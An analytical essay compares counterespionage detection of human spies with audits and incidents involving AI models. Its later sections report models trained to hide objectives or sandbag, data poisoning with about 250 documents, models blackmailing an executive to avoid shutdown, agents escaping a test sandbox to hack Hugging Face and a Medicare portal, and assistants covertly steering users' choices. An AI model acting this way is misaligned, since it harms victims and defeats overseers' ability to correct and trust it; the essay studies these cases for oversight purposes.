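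Herbig explains that many of the people who failed in the 1980s were young enlisted men trying to make some money. An officer who has worked in counterintelligence knows which telephones the FBI listens to and which embassy doors it watches, so the 44 percent figure is not an agency's chance of catching someone like Ames within a year.

Herbig calls the fall in long spying careers, from 37 percent to 18 percent, "a heartening finding for counterespionage". It may be, but the figures would show some decline even if detection had not improved, because her data end in 2015 and include recent spies only if the authorities had already found them. Someone who began spying in 1960 could have continued for 30 years and still be in the data, while someone who began in 2012 could not have reached five years.

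This effect can be strong. Suppose ten people start spying in 1985 and ten more in 2005. In each group, the FBI catches five within a year and the other five after exactly twenty years. A researcher who counts the known cases in 2015 will find all ten spies from the first group, including the five who lasted twenty years. She will find only five from the second group, all caught within a year. Long spying careers will seem to have vanished, although the FBI has not become any quicker at catching spies. Rocha is a real example. He started in 1981 and belongs in the middle column of Herbig's table, but nobody could have put him there in 2015 because he had not yet been caught.

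The changing mix of cases also makes the three periods harder to compare. Traditional spying for a foreign government made up 94 percent of cases in the first period but 78 percent in the last, which included more leaks to the press, breaches of export law and other offences.

Earlier lists had larger gaps. PERSEREC's first study covered 117 spies between 1945 and 1990. Ames, Hanssen, Montes and Rocha had all started spying by 1990, but the study didn't include them because nobody had caught them yet. In 1997, when Hanssen was still working for the FBI, Taylor and Snow described Richard Miller, whom the FBI had arrested in 1984, as "the only FBI agent ever arrested for treason".

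The lists omit spies who were never found, and no statistical method can add them. Their absence makes the average lag before detection look shorter than it is, because some people presumably spied for decades and died without being exposed. It also affects the comparison between methods of detection, because a spy is more likely to appear in the lists if someone defected from the foreign service he worked for or its codes were broken. The lists may therefore overstate how often such evidence turns up.

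The FBI can move quickly when a would-be spy is careless, as it did with Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist in the part of the DIA that looks for disloyal employees. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information* (2025), the FBI received a tip in March 2025 about an email offering secrets to a friendly foreign government. An FBI agent posing as an official of that government replied. Laatsch then copied secrets by hand onto a notepad at his desk, and at the beginning of May he left a thumb drive in a park in Virginia. Later that month he carried out more notes, folded in his clothing. The FBI arrested him on 29 May. He pleaded guilty in August 2026, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*.

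Laatsch was arrested about three months after the tip, and the documents went to the FBI. But like Montes, he had found a way to get secrets past the guards. According to the Justice Department, the investigation began with the tip, not a check of his bag or computer. If he had written to a hostile government that wanted the material, it would have had good reason not to report him.

### Ten spies among 10,000 people

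Routine checks on staff caught none of the five. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains why testing everyone more strictly works badly. The report came from the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. At the time, the Energy Department was using polygraph tests to screen staff at its laboratories.

The council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90. This index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar will react more strongly than a randomly chosen truthful person. A useless test scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The agency also has to choose how strong a reaction counts as failing. A strict threshold fails people even for fairly small reactions, while a lenient one fails only those who react most strongly.

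| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Share of those failing who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | About 1 in 200 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | About 1 in 20 |

With the strict threshold, the agency catches most of the spies but has to investigate about 1,600 people. With the lenient one, it investigates only 41 people, but eight of the ten spies pass and may then look more trustworthy than before.

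Almost everyone who fails the test is innocent because spies are so rare. At the strict threshold, 80 percent of spies and 16 percent of innocent people fail, so failing multiplies the odds of guilt by five. But there are 999 innocent employees for every spy, so the odds that someone who fails is a spy are still only about 1 to 200. Failing at the lenient threshold is stronger evidence and multiplies the odds by about 51, but this raises them only to about 1 to 20.

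The same test would be more useful on a short list. Only about forty CIA employees had access to all the cases Ames betrayed. If the CIA had tested those forty at the strict threshold, it could have expected about six innocent people to fail, with an 80 percent chance that the spy would fail too. Investigators can look into the finances of seven people in a few weeks. Most of the benefit in this example comes from knowing who had access to the lost cases, which required no polygraph.

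Real spies may also be rarer than one in a thousand. Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to secrets ever commit treason. At that rate, an agency using the strict threshold would fail about 16,000 innocent people for an 80 percent chance of catching one spy. Their estimate is based on known cases, so it is probably too low, but the true rate would have to be a hundred times their estimate to match the council's example.

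The National Research Council's assumption about accuracy is also generous, since the median accuracy index in the laboratory data it reviewed was 0.86. If people's reactions follow bell-shaped curves, that small difference would raise the number of innocent people failing the strict test from about 1,600 to roughly 2,500. All 57 studies behind the council's estimates dealt with specific events, usually a mock crime. Whether someone took a particular file is a much clearer question than whether he has ever given secrets to an unauthorised person. The council thought accuracy was almost certainly lower in screening, and that a spy might learn through training to control his reactions.

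Polygraph results in the known cases are discouraging. Ames, Montes and Leandro Aragoncillo all passed tests after they began betraying secrets. Howard did badly on his, but he began talking to the KGB only after the CIA dismissed him over the results.

Agencies drew different lessons from such evidence. In 2006 the Energy Department stopped screening staff with polygraphs unless it had a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The FBI, still dealing with the consequences of the Hanssen case, had introduced random polygraph tests by 2007.

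The FBI's choice is easier to defend as a way to discourage spying than as a way to detect it. The National Research Council accepted that people who believe in the polygraph may confess, or may never apply for a secret job. Montes knew that the DIA did not test applicants, and Hanssen said he would not have spied if he had expected to be caught. But this benefit depends on people believing in the test, and the council warned that the agency might come to believe in it too and relax its other checks. The CIA put its inquiry into Ames on hold a few months after he passed his 1991 test, although it already knew about his unexplained money.

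## AI models that hid aims or exceeded their authority

AI researchers train a model to pursue a hidden objective, then challenge people who don't know the objective to discover it. An intelligence agency can't run a similar test by putting a known mole back to see whether a second team of investigators would find him sooner.

### A mole hunt with a known answer

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment of this kind, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The aim they planted was based on a real weakness in AI training. Developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score a model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. If the scoring has flaws, the model can learn to exploit them instead of giving better answers.

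Marks and colleagues first trained their model on invented documents about supposed flaws in reward models, such as overrating recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most, but not all, of these flaws. The model also exploited the flaws left out of this training, so it had apparently learned the general aim and not just the specific behaviors it was trained on. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim when questioned.

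Four teams investigated the model. Three could search its training data and inspect its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves, and all three found its hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read the replies, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find the objective.

An intelligence agency that rents a commercial model and can only question it would be in the fourth team's position. But one team's failure is weak evidence, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The other three teams also had an advantage that a real investigator might lack, because the training data contained documents describing the flaws the model exploited. It was as if the FBI could have found the KGB's letters to Hanssen in its own files. If a model picked up an objective by accident, there would probably be no such documents.

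### Later audits

Human teams are hard to assemble, and they cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. In July 2025 Trenton Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave the same model to an AI investigator instead. It found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, or 42 percent when they pooled the findings of many investigations. Later that year, in *Auditing games for sandbagging*, Jordan Taylor and colleagues tested a different kind of concealment, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of ability. Questioning the models was not enough to identify the ones that were sandbagging.

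Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version of the exercise in *AuditBench*. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four models, one for each combination of two planting methods and two methods of training the model not to confess. Some of the 56 models were fairly harmless, such as those that grew more cheerful as a conversation went on. The behaviour most relevant to intelligence work was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

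Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator question each model and submit ten guesses about what was wrong with it, and they counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent. With that tool, a helper model wrote the openings of many different texts and the model under investigation continued them. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 percent of the time against the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent against the hardest.

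An agency could repeat the audit to make up for these low rates, but repetition mostly helps with behaviours that the first audit would probably have found anyway. If every attempt had an independent 35.5 percent chance of success, five attempts would find the behaviour at least once about 89 percent of the time. But 35.5 percent is an average, and the rates varied widely. The investigator found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, while in one model it found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. At that rate, five attempts would find the bias at least once about 28 percent of the time.

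Success rates also don't measure how often the investigator would accuse a sound model. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the investigator was told to find it. There were signs that false alarms could be a serious problem. One tool, meant to make the target more honest, often led it to admit to misbehaviour it did not have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

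Another tool gave the investigator summaries of an automated auditor's earlier test conversations with the target. After reading them, the investigator questioned the target only about a third as often, and in half of these attempts it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. It missed some behaviours that it normally found without help. The FBI made a similar mistake when it settled on Brian Kelley as its suspect and spent three years testing that one theory.

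In the later *AuditBench* tests, Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for reading a model's internal activity did worse than the best tools that only prompted it. This weakens the case, which the Marks experiment may seem to support, that investigators need to see inside a model. One explanation that fits both results is that the training data was the most useful thing the three successful teams in the Marks experiment had. None of the *AuditBench* tools let the investigator search that data. The best tool helped by far the most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents, perhaps because the models reproduced some of that material when they continued a text.

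None of these percentages is an estimate of an agency's chance of finding a hidden objective in a model it uses. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour added by brief training may be easier to find than one that develops gradually. But their investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might do better.

### Loyalties planted through training data

The researchers in these experiments controlled the training. A foreign intelligence service would have to influence training run by someone else, and the obvious route is the text that developers collect from the internet, where anyone can publish. In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body), Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere measured how much harmful text an attacker might need to get into the training data.

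Researchers trained models of several sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to find out how many altered documents in the training text it took to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. About 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. If an attacker had needed to alter a fixed share of the text, the largest models would have required about 5,000. A bigger training set therefore gave much less protection than one might expect.

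The experiment did not plant a loyalty, though. Gibberish is simple and easy to notice, while a model with a subtle preference for one country would have to recognise the right subjects and write convincingly about them. Souly and colleagues also used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones and did not test whether an outsider could get the documents past a developer's filters. Sheshadri and colleagues did plant a loyalty, but they used thousands of example conversations or tens of thousands of documents for each behaviour, and nobody tried to stop them. They did not look for the smallest number that would work, so nobody knows whether a few hundred documents could plant a loyalty.

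### Sixteen models in invented companies

In Anthropic's best-known experiment, researchers did not plant an objective in the model. In June 2025 they gave Claude control of a fictional company's email account. As Graves describes, Claude learned from the messages that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon. Claude wrote to Kyle and threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

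*Agentic Misalignment* then tested 16 models from several developers in similar situations. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs. The rate was 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. In another situation, the company's new strategy conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions, and the model had a chance to send confidential documents to a competitor. Models from every developer leaked them in at least some runs.

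These rates are so high because the researchers designed the situations to produce them. They put the compromising information where the model would read it and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement or achieve its goal. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it knew of no such case in real use. The 96 percent figure shows that under extreme pressure these models could blackmail somebody, but it doesn't measure how often a model sorting an agency's reports would misuse what it read.

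In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate "near zero". According to Graves, Anthropic attributed the blackmail by earlier models to their having learned from decades of fiction about machines that resist being switched off. Training on the reasons for good behaviour had worked much better than training on examples of it, which had made little difference.

The improvement may be real, but a model can also behave well because it recognises a test. In the original study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. This doesn't prove that recognising the test changed the model's behaviour, since some other difference between the runs could have affected both what it wrote and what it did. But by 2026 the Kyle scenario was famous,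 so a low score on it is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it would have been in 2025.

### The comparison with talking apes

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, objected to much of this research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (July 2025). They compared it with experiments in the 1960s and 1970s in which researchers tried to teach apes language. Those researchers collected striking anecdotes and read human meaning into ambiguous signs, but often lacked the comparisons needed to rule out simpler explanations. Later work suggested that much of the apparent language was imitation or a response to the trainers' cues.

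Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers who study scheming AI rely too much on vivid examples, seldom define scheming precisely, and describe a model's output in words that assume a motive. A model that writes a threatening email may be completing a story that the experimenters began, with no lasting aim of its own.

The 16-model study partly addresses this. Its researchers counted results over many runs and included a comparison in which the company shared the model's goal and had no plan to replace it. Models almost never misbehaved in that version, so the pressure did make a difference. But this result also supports Summerfield and colleagues' main point, because a model that misbehaves only when someone sets up a conflict seems rather unlike a mole, who is disloyal even without one.

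Graves defends the experiment by saying that "the scenario was engineered. The response was not." That is true but incomplete. If an agency's model leaked a source's name, the agency would lose the source whether the model was pursuing an aim or imitating a thriller. The agency would still need to know which explanation was correct, because they have different implications for what the model would do next and what training would prevent another leak.

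By the time Summerfield and colleagues published, the debate was mostly about invented companies. A year later, AI agents broke into real ones.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. (An AI agent is a model set up to carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

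In August OpenAI published a technical report on break-ins by its AI agents. The company had been testing how well two of its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but on 8 July they found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

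OpenAI says the agents were trying to solve the test problems and had worked out that Hugging Face might hold useful material. This is the company's own account, but it explains the attack without assuming that the agents had a hidden loyalty or were hostile towards Hugging Face.

Training may have encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI found that in one training run, agents increasingly tried to exploit their environment when the proper tools did not work, and were sometimes rewarded when this succeeded. OpenAI appears to have accidentally taught its agents something similar to what Marks and colleagues deliberately taught a model, which was to chase its score by improper means.

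OpenAI had several warnings. Agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software on 12 May. About two weeks later, an internal team saw them doing this and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty traced it to the test but decided not to stop the run. After another alert on 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken control of the software store. They shut it down, reported the weakness they had found, and restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the importance of the agents' messages at the time.

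Part of the problem resembled the Ana Montes case, in which one office had a complaint and another had the details of a trip. OpenAI's staff noticed some of the early misbehaviour quickly, but treated each episode as a technical fault to fix.

Hugging Face had stopped the attack by 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, which carries reporting by Reuters, says OpenAI realised this only after Hugging Face's announcement. A spokeswoman said the reporting contained inaccuracies but did not identify them. OpenAI's own dates broadly match the reporting. The company noticed suspicious activity on its systems on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from a talk OpenAI gave in August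 that when the company asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI found the second case when it reviewed its records after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the review covered billions of test and training runs. In one run, an agent was researching public spending on medicine in Australia. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get unpublished data from one government body and turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The agent broke into the portal after some of its requests were rejected.

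The agent obtained public and non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that they included aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency that runs Medicare saw the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026),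 he criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's systems had not detected the breach.

### Time to notice and time to tell

The detection lag for a human mole ends when the agency identifies him. When an AI agent breaks into somebody else's system, the developer may know what happened long before the victim does, so it is useful to measure the delay between the two as well.

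| Incident | Unauthorised access began | Time until OpenAI identified its agents | Further time until it told the victim | Further time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 9 days | Less than a day | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days |

The Medicare figures are upper limits because OpenAI's staff may have found the breach before 12 August. The Hugging Face figure depends on when the misconduct began. It is 12 days counting from 8 July, when the agents escaped onto the internet, and 73 days counting from 8 May, when an agent first tried to get around the restrictions. The shorter figure is right for the break-in itself, but the longer one better describes how much time OpenAI had to prevent it.

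Some of the earlier activity took even longer to come out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that in September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts on 13 May and used them to probe the site. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the events of that day, but researchers who saw the evidence thought it showed more than the company had described. If they are right, about four months passed before anyone outside OpenAI understood what the agents had done.

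Axios reports that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. It does not date those breaches, so the lag cannot be calculated. The evidence for Google is weaker. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on a regional Ukrainian news site, says that a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May. It does not say when Google found out.

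Anthropic and Meta may have found their breaches only because the attack on Hugging Face prompted them to look. If so, their routine monitoring had not detected the breaches. Similarly, MI5 learned much more about its Cambridge spies after Maclean's flight prompted it to investigate.

Australia has responded to the second kind of delay. In November its government said it would require AI companies to report misbehaving models immediately, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. If such a rule had applied in August and OpenAI had obeyed it, the government would have learned of the Medicare breach at least 29 days sooner. A delay of up to 54 days would have remained, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach.

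These lags are much shorter than Hanssen's 21 years, but the comparison is unfair to the FBI because agents capable of such attacks had existed for only a short time by 2026. No list compiled that year could have contained a long lag, just as Herbig's 2015 list could not contain Manuel Rocha. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also easy to notice, since they overloaded one of OpenAI's own services and Hugging Face announced the attack. The Medicare agent attracted much less attention and took up to six times as long to find.

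A developer has one great advantage over the CIA of the 1980s because it may have a record of nearly everything its AI agents did. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reading old records, without a defector or a purchased file. But it had those records for weeks before it examined them properly, much as the FBI had held its reports of Ames's lunches with a Soviet diplomat for years.

### Break-ins and bad analysis

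In all these incidents, the agents went where they had no permission to go. At Hugging Face they also took private material, the act closest to a spy's theft of secrets. There is less evidence that any of them misled the people looking for them. One of Reuters' sources described earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected, but Reuters could not establish whether the same agents were responsible.

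These cases show no sign that an agent gave a government a distorted judgement. The Medicare agent was the most like an AI analyst, because its task was to research a question and find the figures. It exceeded its authority to get better data, so its answer about medical spending may have been more accurate than an obedient agent's. Someone who checked only the answer's accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a break-in. Conversely, a model that stays within its permitted files can still choose the wrong forty reports out of a thousand, and none of the alarms that eventually went off at OpenAI would detect that.

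## How a distorted AI assistant changes what its users conclude

An AI assistant can lead an analyst to the wrong conclusion without telling her anything false. It can leave a report out of its summary, or rank it so low that she never reaches it. It can add caveats only to the reports on one side of a question. It can choose a comparison that makes an ordinary number look alarming. Loyal analysts also do these things by accident, which is partly why nobody has settled whether Ana Montes slanted her assessments of Cuba.

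### Two accurate summaries of five reports

Suppose troops have gathered near a neighbouring country's border, and an intelligence service has five reports about them. (All the details are invented.)

1. Satellite photographs show 8,000 soldiers near the border. There were 2,000 a month ago, and 12,000 during last year's spring exercise.
2. A villager saw a field hospital arrive. Earlier exercises did not have one.
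3. In an intercepted call, an officer says that commanders have cancelled all leave.
4. A defence ministry official, who has been right before, says the troops will go home on the 20th.
5. Satellite photographs show none of the bridging equipment that the army would need to cross the river along the border.

One assistant writes: "The number of soldiers near the border has risen from 2,000 to 8,000 in a month. An eyewitness saw a field hospital arrive, and earlier exercises did not have one. An officer says commanders have cancelled all leave. One official says the troops will go home on the 20th, but nobody has confirmed this."

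Another writes: "There are 8,000 soldiers near the border, a third fewer than during last year's spring exercise. Photographs show none of the bridging equipment they would need to cross the river. An official who has been right before says the soldiers will go home on the 20th. A single villager reports seeing a field hospital."

A minister will probably expect an attack after reading the first summary and an exercise after reading the second. An editor who checks each sentence of either summary against the reports will find nothing to correct.

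A rough example shows how far the analyst's own estimate could move. Suppose she starts with a 20 percent chance of an attack, and the troop numbers do not change it. She thinks the field hospital multiplies the odds of an attack by four and the cancelled leave doubles them. The official's statement halves them, and the missing bridging equipment cuts them to a quarter. If she treats the reports as independent, all five leave her at 20 percent. Without the report on bridging equipment she would be at 50 percent, or at 67 percent if the first summary's wording also led her to disregard the official. Without the report on cancelled leave she would be at 11 percent, or at 3 percent if the second summary's wording also led her to disregard the villager.

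### How models slant true facts

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested whether AI models write this kind of summary. It used 160 scenarios in which somebody has to make a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, each with three facts in favour and three against. Each model summarised each set of six facts twice, first with neutral instructions and then with instructions saying that it worked for an institution that wanted a particular result, such as more customers. These instructions did not tell it to mislead anyone.

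The 12 model versions tested rarely left out unfavourable facts. Even in the worst case, the institution's goal tilted the selection by only about one fact in every eleven summaries. Instead, the models changed the order and wording of the facts. In the version with the largest change in order, the goal made a favourable fact 17 percentage points more likely to come before an unfavourable one. All 12 also described the facts in terms more favourable to the institution. For example, writing "just $8,900" keeps the number accurate but makes it sound small.

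A summary can easily fit six facts, so this result does not show that a model would leave little out when condensing a thousand reports into one page. Giannouris and colleagues also measured what the models wrote, but did not test whether reading it changed anyone's decisions.

A model can also add a slant without being given an employer's goal. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) compared news summaries by AI models with summaries by people, and found that several of the models used more framing, meaning wording that guides how a reader interprets the facts. They did so even in science and public health, where readers expect neutral language. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) links training on human feedback, a standard way of making models more helpful, to more statements that are true but misleading.

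### Experiments that measured users' decisions

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people everyday problems about either a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, or an emotional difficulty, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each problem had four possible solutions, one good and three harmful in some way. The participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. Some participants had a neutral assistant, while others had one with secret instructions to steer them towards a particular harmful option.

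In the purchase problems, people with the manipulative assistant switched to a harmful option about 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for people with the neutral assistant. The paper's abstract gives 62 and 36 percent, so the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. In the emotional problems, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. The researchers also gave one version of the manipulative assistant a list of established psychological tactics, but it changed no more decisions than the version that had only the hidden aim.

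Sabour and colleagues did not ask participants whether they suspected a hidden motive, but some brought it up themselves. In the purchase problems, 13 percent of those with the simpler manipulative assistant did so, as did 29 percent of those whose assistant had the list of tactics. Even so, 87 percent of those who used the simpler one called it helpful.

The experiment shows that an assistant with a hidden aim can change people's choices, but not that it can do so using only true statements. The assistants were free to lie, and the one with the list of tactics sometimes invented information. The products were also imaginary, and nobody could lose money.

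*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger experiment from early 2026, in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose an e-book that they would actually receive. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and the rest used a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

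| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without the user noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

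The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no steering scores zero. Only 14.6 percent of participants who used the covert chatbot said they noticed any bias, but it changed the choice of about one person in seven compared with the chatbot that described books neutrally. The chatbot that persuaded openly changed more choices, but more people noticed. A model trying to keep an analyst's trust for years would have a similar reason to push gently.

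The two best predictors that a participant would choose a sponsored book were the chatbot adding caveats to the other books and describing them briefly and flatly. The second troop summary treats the villager's report in much the same way. Salvi and colleagues caution that the models chose these tactics as each conversation developed, so the link may not be causal. The models seldom invented facts about the books.

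Showing the sponsored books first made little difference when the descriptions were neutral. But those users could easily swipe through the other books, while an analyst with a thousand reports could not easily look through them all.

Choosing a novel is also a matter of taste, and a reader with no strong preference loses little by following a suggestion. People may resist more on questions they care about. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied the weightier subjects of public policy, finance and health. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, or read one-sided information cards. In one version the researchers told the model to pursue its goal without deceiving people or making anything up.

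Overall, the model changed both what people believed and what they did, including how they committed money. But how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so an agency that counted loaded phrases in an assistant's drafts would learn little about how far the drafts had misled its analysts. The results also differed between subjects and countries, which is a reason not to apply these percentages to intelligence work.

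An assistant can influence people who think they are doing the writing themselves. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected the opinions they expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why. People who write with an AI model spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the ones it offers. A CIA analyst who starts from an AI draft of a key judgement would work in the same way.

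### Who trusts the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. People may follow its bad advice, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Some people make the opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion, and reject a system that is more reliable than they are.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both in a national-security task with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

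People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot trust it about the right amount.

The switching rates alone do not establish this, because the most experienced people switched even less often than the beginners who were supposedly averse to AI, and because changing an answer can be the right decision. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in the practice rounds. Among them, people with more AI background were better at telling when to accept the AI's correction, and their accuracy rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

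Participants also found the task very hard, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system that the researchers describe as extensively tested, so some of the apparent over-trust was sensible. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice only 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. A senior analyst working on her own country is probably more like the people with perfect scores.

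In May 2025 researchers ran the same task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all rounds and the public in 9.0 percent. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for practice scores and other differences, the estimates were about 8 and 18 percent. The researchers suggest that military training helped. But the public had taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so the cadets' greater familiarity with AI might explain part of the gap.

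Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates how much they distrusted the AI. The number of cadet trials, 516, is close to the total number of easier rounds with an AI adviser, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change.

Expertise may also protect people less than the cadets' results suggest. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment with 290 people in which an AI recommendation made them reach a judgement on less evidence. Experts were as susceptible as novices. Overall performance stayed the same but the mix of errors changed, so an agency that counted only how often its analysts were right would not notice. For example, an analyst who is quicker to accept signs of an attack might miss fewer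 real attacks but raise more false warnings.

The effort of checking also matters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Looking for a missing report takes far more work than correcting a label, because the analyst has to read what the assistant left out.

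### Whether reviewers would catch the slant

Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and their participants were students. No equivalent study of working intelligence analysts appears to have been published. In most of these experiments, people worked alone on a short task. Finished intelligence takes longer to produce, and several people challenge it before it reaches a minister.

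A colleague who had seen the satellite photographs of the river would ask why the first troop summary did not mention bridging equipment. Because colleagues can catch omissions like this, a manipulative assistant would probably change an agency's final judgement less often than people followed a similar assistant in an experiment.

But the colleague can ask that question only if she has seen the photographs. A reviewer who works from the AI's draft is missing the same information as the analyst who submitted it. She may also be less likely to look further. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites evidence that people who see such a summary are less likely to click on the links below it.

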